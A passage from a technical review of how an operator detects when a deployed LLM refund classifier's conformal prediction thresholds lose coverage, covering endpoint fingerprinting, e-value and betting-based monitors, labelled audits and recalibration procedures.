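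Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop runs it every hour for a month and the noise is independent each time, the chance of at least one false alarm at the one-in-a-thousand level is about 50%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. If this holds for each new e-value whatever the earlier ones were, the operator can multiply them together, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 when nothing has changed is at most one in a thousand. The paper's Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with one stored baseline, which can violate this condition because an unusual baseline makes all the later comparisons look suspicious.

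The monitor sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint and compares the whole distribution of replies. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new serving software and a change from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the next fingerprint. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. At one fingerprint every four hours, that delay would leave the desk using an outdated threshold for three days.

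The monitor also ran on commercial services. It flagged a change at Parasail, which hosts open models, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint for one model triggered an alarm in November 2025. Coverage can still hold despite constant alarms, because the scores can remain exchangeable if the host assigns requests at random to the same mixture of machines during calibration and afterwards.

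### Tolerant and sensitive tests

KBF flagged none of nine services that ran models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. That suits a test for catching dishonest resellers, since honest ones may use these formats. But the refund desk needs to know about the formats because they can alter scores. Fang and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, which compared answers probe by probe and distinguished four of the nine services from the original.

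Chauvin and colleagues look for inputs on which a model's two most likely next tokens, the units of text it produces, are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect on tied inputs and almost impossible to detect on untied ones. To find tied inputs, they send many random inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They ran the method on 131 services at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that also see only the output. Where a provider returns token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting changes as small as a single step of further training.

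A test this sensitive can raise alarms for changes too small to affect any decision, as with the corrected comma. The shop can make alarms more relevant by using its own calibration claims as probes. It could rescore them every night and count how many correct decisions have crossed the threshold. An update that changes the model's answers about boiling points but not its refund scores would then raise no alarm.

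### When the conversation changes the answers

Most behavioural tests collect their reference answers in fresh conversations. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, shows that this can mislead, because a model's style depends on the preceding text. Tian studied resellers that start a conversation with the advertised model and then switch to a cheaper one, which tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a classifier detected the substitute in its next reply 72% of the time, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. When the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was the substitute, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

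A long conversation can also make an unchanged model look like a different one. Tian asked models for random numbers and set the alarm threshold using answers from fresh conversations. In long conversations, this test wrongly flagged Sonnet 28% of the time and the open model Gemma-3-27B every time. Asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. A reduced version of KBF, tested on two open models, was much more reliable, flagging 3% of unchanged models and 97% of substitutes.

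Tian's remedy, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the reseller's reply among these reference replies. If the reseller is honest, its reply and the references are exchangeable, so every rank is equally likely. Conformal prediction uses the same rank argument, which holds for any way of scoring the replies. With four references, an honest reply ranks last one time in five, so one reply cannot be strong evidence and the test combines several. After four replies, it wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of substitutes. The 16 reference calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

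The auditor has to fix the number of replies in advance. Tian also tried a version that lets the auditor check after every reply and stop at any time, but it detected only 9% of substitutes after four replies.

Tian recommends collecting the references at the same time as the reply, because providers change their systems. In an earlier run, the references were collected two to four days after the replies, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions, where about one was expected. Three or more rejections would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and that run also used a different reasoning setting, so it is weak evidence about how long a gap the test can tolerate.

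Fresh references also cannot show whether the refund desk is still using the model the shop calibrated. If the provider has updated the model, the reply and the fresh references both come from the new version, and the test passes. That is enough for a reseller's customer, who only wants to know whether a reply comes from today's official model. The shop needs answers stored at calibration, or fresh ones from a preserved copy of the old model, such as open weights that it runs itself. Tian's results still apply to how the shop collects these answers, so the stored ones should come from probes surrounded by the same kind of prompt, policy text and conversation as a real claim.

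### Suspending the system until someone revalidates it

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents at financial institutions that turn a detected change into an automatic stop. When a provider releases a new model version, the institution immediately suspends the agent, marks it "Pending Revalidation" and discards its old behavioural baseline. The agent returns only after passing new validation, and no one can waive this for the two higher-risk tiers. The agent is also suspended if the hash of its running prompt doesn't match the registered hash.

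The proposed checks are less frequent for lower-risk agents. In the top tier, the prompt check happens at every use and the check for a new model version happens hourly. Both happen daily in the middle tier and weekly in the lowest. If the refund desk handled 1,000 claims a day and checked weekly, it could decide almost 7,000 claims with an outdated threshold. Checking the version more often does not help if the provider reports the same version after an update.

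Narayanan and Nagaraj treat statistical evidence more cautiously than a hash mismatch. If an agent's recorded reasoning drifts moderately from its baseline, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working. A large or persistent drift suspends the agent. They also show that a wrong estimate of ordinary noise can make such a rule unreliable. Their monitor compares 500 validation records with 100 recent ones. A common shortcut sets the alarm level by comparing two halves of the validation records. The recent sample is smaller and therefore noisier than either half, so the shortcut flagged about 90% of unchanged top-tier agents. Setting the alarm level by resampling with the real sample sizes fixed this.

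The evidence comes from a simulation of 17 invented agents with artificial data. It shows that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real updates would suspend a system or how many of those suspensions would be necessary. If the shop edited its prompt every week and each revalidation took two days, people would have to handle every claim for two days out of seven.

Akhtyamov lists "exogenous model change", in which the provider updates the model while the instructions stay the same, as a threat that the credit-pipeline design does not mitigate. The design's log is proof of which instructions were in force, but a hosted model may respond to the same instructions differently the next day. Akhtyamov writes that reproducible behaviour would also require fixed model versions and decoding settings, recorded tool responses and regular probes with a fixed set of prompts. The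 published tests could not examine this threat because they used a deterministic rule with added noise instead of a language model.

### The same system with different coverage

A fingerprint tests whether a component has changed, not whether coverage still holds. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) describes a change that may barely affect coverage. When a system starts compressing scores before sending them over a network, keeping the old threshold reduces coverage by a bounded amount, which is small if compression barely shifts the scores and few of them lie near the threshold. A hash of the configuration would change in the same way whether the loss was small or large.

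Coverage can also fall while every fingerprint matches, as it did at the refund desk when gifts grew to half of all claims. No set of probes would reveal this drop, because the model still gives each claim the same scores as before. To detect it, the shop has to determine the correct decisions for some current claims.

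## Detecting lost coverage with labelled audits

In a labelled audit, the shop draws a random sample of recent claims, establishes the correct decision on each, and counts the prediction sets that omit it. Unlabelled claims cannot replace labelled ones, for the reason given in the section on policy text, and fingerprints check only components.

### Measuring the miss rate directly

If every recent claim has the same chance of selection, the sample's miss rate is an unbiased estimate of the miss rate among all recent claims. The audit counts a miss whenever a set leaves out the correct decision, whatever the cause. It can therefore detect coverage lost to a silent model update, a reworded policy or a surge of gift returns, but it doesn't identify which one occurred.

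The audit measures the miss rate of the one threshold in use, so a rate of 13% instead of 10% may result from an unlucky calibration set (see the second section) rather than a failure of exchangeability.

The shop only needs to investigate sampled refund claims whose prediction sets contain a single decision, because a set with both decisions always contains the correct one and an empty set never does. If half of all claims have single-decision sets, a sample of 250 requires about 125 investigations.

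By the Clopper–Pearson bound from the first section, m sampled cases without an error support an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence if 0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05. The shop therefore needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 cases. If one of the cases is an error, it needs 473. The bound is less reassuring for a 10% budget. With 25 misses in 250 claims, exactly on target, the upper bound is about 13.7%.

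### How many misses occur before the alarm

Suppose the desk now handles 10,000 claims a day and audits 1% of them, which gives 100 labels a day. It normally misses 10% and wants to notice a rise to 15%. The shop plans a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, known as its power. By the usual normal approximation, the number of labels is

n ≈ [(1.645 · √(0.10 · 0.90) + 0.842 · √(0.15 · 0.85)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

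The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution cut-offs for 5% and 80%. With 250 labels, the shop raises the alarm at 34 or more misses. Because misses come in whole numbers, the exact false-alarm chance is about 4% and the exact power about 76%, slightly below the planned 5% and 80%.

Collecting 250 labels takes two and a half days. In that time the desk decides 25,000 claims and makes about 1,250 more misses than it would have at the old rate.

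| Miss rate rises from 10% to | Labels needed | Days at 100 labels a day | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 | 14.7 | 2,940 |
| 15% | 250 | 2.5 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 70 | 0.7 | 700 |

The smallest rise in the miss rate causes the most extra misses before the desk detects it, because the number of labels needed to detect it grows faster than the number of extra misses per day shrinks. At a given audit rate, the total number of extra misses does not depend on how many claims the desk handles. A desk that handles 1,000 claims a day and audits 1% of them needs 25 days to collect 250 labels, and makes 1,250 extra misses in that time. Auditing 2% would halve both.

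### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

The calculation above assumes a single test that starts when the miss rate rises. An operator doesn't know when that will happen, so has to keep testing. As with repeated fingerprint tests, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test. Independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days.

Testing the running total instead has the same problem, because each check gives an unlucky streak another chance to cross the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show this with simulated coin flips. A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once. When they checked it after each new observation, up to 1,000, the share of sequences with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Dividing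 the 10% among all the checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 10%, but each check then requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so the operator learns of real damage later.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this trade-off by limiting the chance that a false alarm ever happens, however often the operator looks.

### Betting against the error budget

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build such a test from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system misses more often than its budget b allows. After each audited claim, the wealth changes to

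Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(Mₜ − b)),

where Mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The stake λₜ must lie between 0 and 1/b, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the label.

Let b = 0.10 and let the stake always be 5/9. A miss then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a covered claim multiplies it by about 0.944. These are the steps for five claims:

| Claim | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
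| 1 | Covered | 0.944 |
| 2 | Covered | 0.892 |
| 3 | Missed | 1.338 |
| 4 | Covered | 1.264 |
| 5 | Missed | 1.895 |

If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. The multipliers are therefore e-values, like those in the previous section. By Ville's inequality, a shop that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is because a gambler who stops at 20 still has an average wealth of at most 1, and the wealth is never negative, so at most one run in 20 can reach 20.

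If the miss rate is 15% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 250 labels on average. The single test needed about as many, but the shop can now check after every label. The stake of 5/9 is best only for a miss rate of exactly 15%, so a gambler who doesn't know the new rate can adjust the stake to the results so far. Betting the maximum, 1/b = 10, would be a mistake because the first covered claim would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

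A long stable period before the miss rate rises also slows detection. If the shop audits 500 claims while the miss rate is exactly 10%, the wealth typically falls to about 0.004. If the miss rate then rises to 15%, the wealth takes roughly 690 more labels to reach 20. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) recommend two classical procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. CUSUM compares the current wealth with its lowest earlier value, so old losses no longer count. The guarantee is weaker, because although the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations at an alarm level of c, a false alarm may become almost certain over a long enough deployment.

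### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk and colleagues apply the bet to exchangeability, and call the resulting test a conformal test martingale. For each new case, the test computes a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. It breaks ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the rank argument from the first section shows that these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

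One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so the wealth grows when new cases fit unusually badly. P-values of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 would raise it from 1 to 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.45, or about 2.4. Vovk and colleagues divide the starting wealth among this bet, the opposite bet and no bet, and occasionally move some of it between them. The bets may depend only on earlier p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if a test used the full data, its wealth would never change under exchangeability, and it could not detect anything.

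Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red ones. They set the alarm to go off at a wealth of 100, which kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. The median delay ranged from 55 to 720 wines, depending on the model and the score. A score that measured only how far a wine's inputs lay from the training data, without using its quality rating, raised the alarm after 29 wines. But such an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, and the predictions may still be as good as before.

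Such a test can also miss a drastic change in the data. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) points out that p-values can remain evenly spread after the change, so the gambler has nothing to bet on. In that case, prediction sets built from the same p-values still have the right overall coverage. Any hidden damage would have to be something overall coverage does not measure, such as errors becoming rarer for clothing but more common for electronics.

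If a model keeps learning in use, each update can change its scores, so the score sequence may stop being exchangeable even if the incoming cases have not changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful the test is when the scores come from a monitored model that keeps learning.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid alarms about harmless changes, using the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. An alarm would be unnecessary if more young adults arrived, because their cases are well represented in the training data and easier to predict. The hospital would need to know if much older patients arrived, or if a new microbe made children severely ill. The method runs one test on the inputs alone and a second on inputs and outcomes together. When the first detects a change, the second starts to reweight the old cases, as in weighted conformal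 prediction. An alarm from the second test alone suggests that the correct answers have changed for the same inputs. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theory, which had left out a needed assumption, and state that the experiments are unaffected.

### Alarms that respond only to harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the quantity the operator cares about, the error rate. Their method uses labelled cases from before deployment to compute an upper bound on the error rate at that stage. It then updates an anytime-valid lower bound on the error rate after deployment, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. If the operator sets the tolerance at five percentage points, smaller increases in the error rate do not count as harmful.

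One experiment monitored the prediction sets of an image classifier, with a permitted miss rate of 10% and a tolerance of five percentage points. Artificial fog visibly changed the test images at all three levels tested, but only the heaviest fog consistently reduced coverage enough to trigger the alarm.

When conditions drift, this method tests the average error rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and 20% afterwards. The running average doesn't pass 15% until the shop has collected another 1,000 labels. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the error rate has exceeded the limit at any time. Their method can monitor many candidate thresholds at once, but its false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately and doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

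Audits are usually limited by the supply of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements them with labels from another model. Suppose the other model's labels give a miss rate of 8% on 1,500 claims that people haven't labelled. On 100 claims that people have also labelled, the model's labels give 7% and the human labels give 11%. The model's labels understate the rate by four points there, so adding four points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the model's labels are, although poor labels save little human effort.

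In a question-answering test, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200. Each step had one true label and 15 model-made labels. The running error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the alarm at about step 530, and the new method at about step 500. When GPT-4.1 was the labeller and the degree of reliance on it was chosen automatically, the alarm came at about step 450. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance to 5% would lengthen the delays.

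### An alarm that survives upgrades

All these tests assume that the operator leaves the monitored system alone. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) extend the bet to a system whose operator keeps replacing the model, the documents it retrieves or the threshold. The operator has to follow three rules:

1. Choose the new configuration first, and only then draw fresh labelled cases to calibrate it.
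2. Charge every calibration, including discarded ones, to a single error budget for the whole deployment.
3. Fix the threshold, the permitted miss rate and the stake before each case arrives.

The first rule prevents the mistake described in the first section, using the same cases to choose a configuration and to calibrate it. In a simulation with a target miss rate of 10%, Dubey and Huo chose the best of 100 candidates. The miss rate was 15.9% when they reused the same cases to set the threshold and 9.9% when they used fresh cases.

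The second rule deals with bounds that are wrong by chance. Each calibration produces an allowance, an upper bound on the new threshold's miss rate. If an operator calibrates 100 times and each allowance has a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is too low. Dividing the 5% among the 100 calibrations keeps that chance below 5%.

One wealth process runs through all the changes without a reset, and the current allowance replaces the budget b in the formula. Suppose the operator allows a 2.5% chance of error for the allowances and 2.5% for the bet, and raises the alarm when wealth reaches 40. The chance of ever raising an alarm while every configuration stays within its true limit is then at most 5%, however many upgrades there are. Calibration cases must still resemble the cases that follow, at least until a fault occurs that the alarm is meant to detect.

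The allowance can be far above the target. With 100 calibration cases, a 10% target and two planned calibrations, it is 17.5%, so the monitor will not count a 15% miss rate as a failure. With 1,000 cases, the allowance would be about 12%.

Dubey and Huo tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on ten-choice academic questions, replacing one with the other halfway through each run. They computed the new threshold from either the incoming model's scores, as the first rule requires, or the outgoing model's scores.

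| Swap, with the same kinds of question | Misses before | Misses after, incoming model's scores | Misses after, outgoing model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model to smaller | 8.9% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Smaller model to larger | 11.9% | 7.5% | 5.4% |

Recalibration on the right scores prevented the loss after the downgrade. But when the miss rate rose to 15.4%, the monitor raised no alarm in any of the 200 runs, because 15.4% is below 17.5%. An operator who cares about the 10% target would need a larger calibration set or a separate audit against 10%.

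In another set of runs, philosophy questions gradually replaced the others, and the operator swapped models once the evidence began to build. The miss rate after the swap was 21% to 22%. The monitor still raised the alarm in 92.5% of the upgrade runs and 95.5% of the downgrade runs. In the downgrade runs, the median delay between the change in questions and the alarm was 1,086 labels.

The delay depends strongly on how far misses exceed the allowance. In simulations with an allowance of 15.5%, Dubey and Huo introduced the change after 2,000 labels and followed it for another 6,000. With an excess of two percentage points, the monitor detected the change in only 31% of runs. With an excess of four points, it detected the change in almost every run, with a median delay of 3,047 labels, or about a month at 100 labels a day. An excess of 15 points cut the median delay to 687 labels.

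A separate comparison allowed a miss rate of 10%. When the rate rose to 12.3%, the monitor detected the change within 3,000 labels in 60% of runs, compared with 34% for a conformal test martingale. At 14.6%, both detected it in at least 97% of runs. The monitor's median delay fell from 1,101 labels at a miss rate of 14.6% to 139 at 41%. Classical procedures that were given the new miss rate in advance took between 24 and 442 labels. The earlier calculation's figure of 250 labels is therefore optimistic for an operator who doesn't know when the miss rate will change or by how much.

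Dubey and Huo also changed the scores in three ways that did not affect which cases were misses. Their monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, while the conformal test martingale raised one in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs for the three changes. The martingale correctly detected that the scores had changed, but an operator responding to its alarm would have investigated a system whose coverage was intact.

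The monitor performed best in a replay of stored Qwen2.5 scores, where the questions switched to a single subject after 500 cases. It detected the change in all 210 runs that a separate audit had classed as harmful, and raised no alarm in 222 runs with a harmless change or none. But the harmful changes were often very large. In a follow-up on unused philosophy questions, 23% to 47% of sets left out the correct answer, and the median detection delay was 149 labels. The prediction sets were also of little practical use, because before any change they contained an average of 8.6 of the ten options.

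### Auditing the assumptions of a repair

Labels can also test whether a repair's assumptions hold. The CS-WCP method of Shihab and Afrin adjusts a threshold to new group proportions, on the assumption that nothing has changed within the groups. Their audit labels some old and some new cases in each group. In their experiments, each case is an answer that a model has judged, and the label records whether the judgement was correct. The audit rejects the assumption if the share of correct judgements in a group differs between the old and new cases by more than chance would explain.

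The audit can also give a lower limit, but not an upper one, on the loss of guaranteed coverage. Suppose that at the refund desk, allowing for sampling error, "approve" used to be correct for 70% to 80% of gift claims and is now correct for 50% to 62%. The gap between the ranges is eight percentage points. If gifts make up at least 40% of new claims, the loss is at least half of 0.40 × 0.08, or 1.6 percentage points.

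Shihab and Afrin's audit rejected the assumption in 71 of their 336 natural shifts and in none of the constructed shifts, where it held by design. The lower limit was above zero in only 16 of the natural shifts, and in three after correcting for multiple tests. The largest of these limits was 7.4 points.

The other 265 natural shifts may still include real changes. With few labels, the ranges are wide and can overlap even if the true shares differ. Changes can also cancel within a group. If damaged gifts that used to deserve approval no longer do, and an equal number of late gifts now do, the share of gift claims that deserve approval stays the same even though many correct decisions have changed. Shihab and Afrin therefore write that a failure to reject is not validation. A rejection also does not prove that coverage has fallen below target, since the method's sets may be large enough to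 absorb the change. To check coverage, the shop has to count the misses on new labelled claims.

### Answers that never arrive

A random sample of claims loses its value if the shop can establish the correct decision for only some of them, and the desk's own decisions partly determine which ones. When the shop denies a return, the customer keeps the item, so nobody can inspect it to check whether the claim was honest. When the shop approves a refund without asking for the item back, it may never discover that a claim was false.

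Complaints are a poor substitute for a sample. Suppose the desk wrongly denies 50 claims and wrongly approves 50. If half of the wrongly denied customers complain and none of the wrongly approved ones do, the shop learns of only 25 of the 100 errors. Because all 25 are wrong denials, it might also conclude that the desk is too strict, even though the two kinds of error are equally common.

The shop can reduce this bias by selecting audit claims at random before the desk's decision takes effect. It then asks every selected customer to send in the item, and staff decide the claim without seeing the desk's decision. This adds postage costs, takes time, and delays some refunds that are obviously due, but it makes the claims the desk would deny as likely to be labelled correctly as those it would approve.

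Some sampled claims will stay unresolved, perhaps because the customer never sends the item. Leaving them out would bias the result if they are harder or more often dishonest than the rest. Suppose the shop samples 300 claims, finds 27 misses and cannot resolve 15. The sample's miss rate is then between 9% (27/300) and 14% (42/300). Only the higher figure, which counts every unresolved claim as a miss, gives a safe bound.

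### Answers that arrive late

Fraud may surface only after months, for instance when a bank reports that the buyer used a stolen card. If honest claims get their labels sooner, the early results understate the miss rate. Suppose a sample of 100 claims contains ten misses, and eight of them are frauds that surface after three months. A week after the decisions, the shop has 92 labels and two misses, which suggests a miss rate of 2.2% instead of 10%.

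Dubey and Huo's guarantee allows late labels for a single configuration, but only if the length of the delay is unrelated to whether the set missed. The refund desk's delays don't meet that condition. The desk could instead count each claim when it reaches a fixed age, say 90 days, so that the delay no longer depends on the outcome. The audit would then measure only errors found within 90 days and miss any fraud that surfaces later.

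In Dubey and Huo's simulations, a fixed delay in getting labels postponed the alarm by exactly that delay and didn't change the number of labels needed. At 10,000 claims a day, a rise in misses from 10% to 15% causes 45,000 extra misses during a 90-day wait. Alongside the slow audit, the shop can run a faster one in which experts label sampled claims within a few days. This will detect a misread policy quickly, but it will miss a stolen card that the experts have no way to recognise.

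### When the average hides a failing group

Suppose 5% of claims concern a new line of headphones, and the miss rate on these claims rises from 10% to 50% while the rate on all other claims stays at 10%. The overall miss rate rises only to 12%. According to the earlier table, an audit of the overall rate needs about 1,470 labels, or 15 days, to detect this increase reliably.

An audit of the headphone claims alone needs eight labels. If the shop raises the alarm at three or more misses among eight, it has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm and an 86% chance of detecting the rise. The daily sample of 100 contains about five headphone claims, so the shop would have enough labels within two days without collecting extra.

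With the same thresholds, Dubey and Huo's system missed the correct answer on 5% of engineering questions and 48% of philosophy questions. If philosophy questions made up a twentieth of the traffic, their high miss rate would have little effect on the overall rate.

Testing many groups separately adds false alarms, as repeated looks do. With 20 groups and a 5% test for each, the shop should expect one false alarm per round even if nothing has changed. To correct for this, the shop can give each group its own gambler and raise the alarm when the average of the 20 wealths reaches 20, because an average of fair bets is also fair. If only one group is failing and the other gamblers have lost nearly everything, that group's gambler must reach a wealth of 400. Since wealth grows by multiplication, this takes about twice as many labels from the group as reaching 20.

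The shop has to define the groups before it looks at the labels it will test them on, because if it searched those labels for the worst-looking group, it would always find one. It can only define groups by traits it records. If the desk fails on claims written in Polish and the shop doesn't record the language, those failures appear only in the overall miss rate.

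## Restoring a guarantee after a change

When a threshold is out of date, the operator has to compute a new one, and the damage in the meantime depends largely on who made the change. The shop decides when its own prompt edits, model upgrades and policy revisions take effect, so it can calibrate the new version first and avoid losing coverage. It does not control when gift season begins, a new kind of fraud appears or a provider makes a silent update, so it can only react to these changes once it notices them.

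### Calibrating a new version before it acts

The refund desk can prepare its own changes in five steps:

1. The shop fixes every part of the new version, including the prompt, model, settings and policy text.
2. The current version keeps deciding claims. The new version scores copies of the same claims, but nothing happens as a result of its scores.
3. Staff establish the correct decisions for a random sample of these claims, using the new policy text if it has changed.
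4. The shop computes a threshold from the new version's scores for the correct decisions, and counts how many claims the new version would automate.
5. The shop switches to the new version and the new threshold at the same moment.

If claims keep coming from the same source, those in the sample are exchangeable with those that arrive after the switch. The old threshold stays valid until the switch, so the desk never runs on a mismatched one. If only the scoring changes, the shop can use claims from recent audits, whose labels are still correct. This kind of recalibration cut Qwen3-4B's error rate from 20.3% to 6.7% in the prompt experiment. If step 4 shows that the new version would automate almost nothing, the shop can abandon it before it affects any customer.

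A shop that wants to test the new threshold on further labelled claims should not split related claims between the calibration and test sets. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) measured the effect of such splitting on forecasts of how many tokens a chatbot's next reply would need. Shuffling individual replies, so that one conversation could supply both calibration and test cases, inflated measured coverage by 0.26 percentage points. This effect was small, but it could be larger at a shop where a few customers file many similar claims.

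A silent run cannot show how customers will respond to the new version. It also works poorly for an agent that acts in several steps. If the new version would have asked a customer for a photograph but the old one did not, the new version has no photograph to assess.

### How many labels a new threshold needs

The threshold, which is the k-th smallest of n scores with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, is finite only if k ≤ n, or

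n ≥ 1/α − 1.

After a change, split conformal prediction needs at least 9 new labeled cases to set a finite threshold for an error budget of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With so few cases, the coverage of any one threshold can be far from the target.

If cases are independent and scores are continuous, the spread in coverage has an exact formula. Converting the scores of correct answers to percentiles of their true distribution makes them uniform between 0 and 1, and a threshold's coverage is then its percentile. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n such scores, its coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which has mean m = k/(n+1) and standard deviation √(m(1−m)/(n+2)).

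For n = 200 and α = 0.10, k is 181, and the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/202), or about 2.1 percentage points. The table covers other values of n at the same α.

| Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 9.0 points | 32% |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points | 24% |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 points | 16% |
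| 650 | 586th | 1.2 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | 2% |

Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many labels. A shop with only 200 labels can use a higher threshold, as in the high-probability bound of the first section. If it sets the threshold at the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st, the chance that coverage is below 90% is about 3%, but more claims go to people.

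After an outside change, extra misses continue while the shop collects these labels. Suppose the miss rate rises from 10% to 15% at the desk that handles 10,000 claims a day and labels 100 of them. Detecting the rise takes about two and a half days, as the previous section showed, and collecting 650 more labels takes another six and a half. The desk makes about 4,500 extra misses in those nine days. If it labels 1,000 claims a day after detecting the rise, it collects the 650 labels within a day and makes about 1,600 extra misses in total.

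To save time, the shop might reuse the labels that led to the alarm, but some of those claims may predate the change. In the earlier example, a new model replaced every score by its square root and coverage fell to 81%. If a third of the new calibration scores still come from the old model, the new threshold is about 0.94 instead of 0.95, and coverage recovers only to 88%.

### Choosing a threshold and checking it

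A shop often has several candidates, such as ten new prompts. Suppose 12% of automated decisions would be wrong with each prompt, and the shop accepts a prompt if at most 20 of 200 checked decisions are wrong. A single prompt passes by luck about 23% of the time. If the prompts' errors were independent, at least one of the ten would pass 92% of the time, and its error rate would still be 12%. The shop therefore needs fresh labels to check the prompt it chooses (see the first section).

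*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the labels in half for a model that either chooses among listed options or declines to answer. It uses one half to build a risk score and propose thresholds, and the other half to test the thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if the 90% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among answered cases is below 10%. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

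Testing the thresholds in order makes it safe to test many of them on the same half. A threshold is bad if its true error rate is above 10%. The system can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%, however many others follow it. Picking the best-looking threshold from the whole list would give every bad one a separate chance to pass.

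Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for certification, so a threshold needs a lower observed error rate to pass. With 200 answered cases for certification, a threshold can pass with up to 14 errors (7%), but with 100 it can pass with at most five (5%).

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates a cut-off for whole runs of an AI agent, including its searches and tool calls. The system accepts a run if its risk score is at or below the cut-off, and the loss is 1 for an accepted run that contains a failure. Conformal risk control gives the most permissive cut-off that meets the risk limit. An operator can then use the same data to choose a stricter cut-off, for instance after weighing the cost of human review, and the guarantee still holds without extra labels. This works because a stricter cut-off accepts no additional runs, so it cannot increase the loss on any run. The guarantee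 limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs.

### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that keep changing. Instead of waiting for an alarm, the operator adjusts the error budget used to compute the threshold after each labelled case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the adjusted target for case t, and errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast αₜ changes. The threshold for each case is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, so a smaller αₜ means a higher threshold.

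With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a covered case raises the working budget by 0.001 and a miss lowers it by 0.009:

| Labelled claim | Result | Working budget before | Working budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covered | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 2 | Covered | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| 3 | Missed | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| 4 | Covered | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| 5 | Missed | 0.094 | 0.085 |

One miss lowers the budget as much as nine covered claims raise it, so the budget stays level on average only when one claim in ten is a miss. After the square-root change, the budget would have to settle near 0.051 to restore 90% coverage. The miss rate starts at 19%, and on average about nine tenths of the excess over 10% is gone after 125 labels.

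Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, give a short proof of a long-run bound that they credit to Gibbs and Candès. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

(average of errₜ) − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌T₊₁)/(Tγ),

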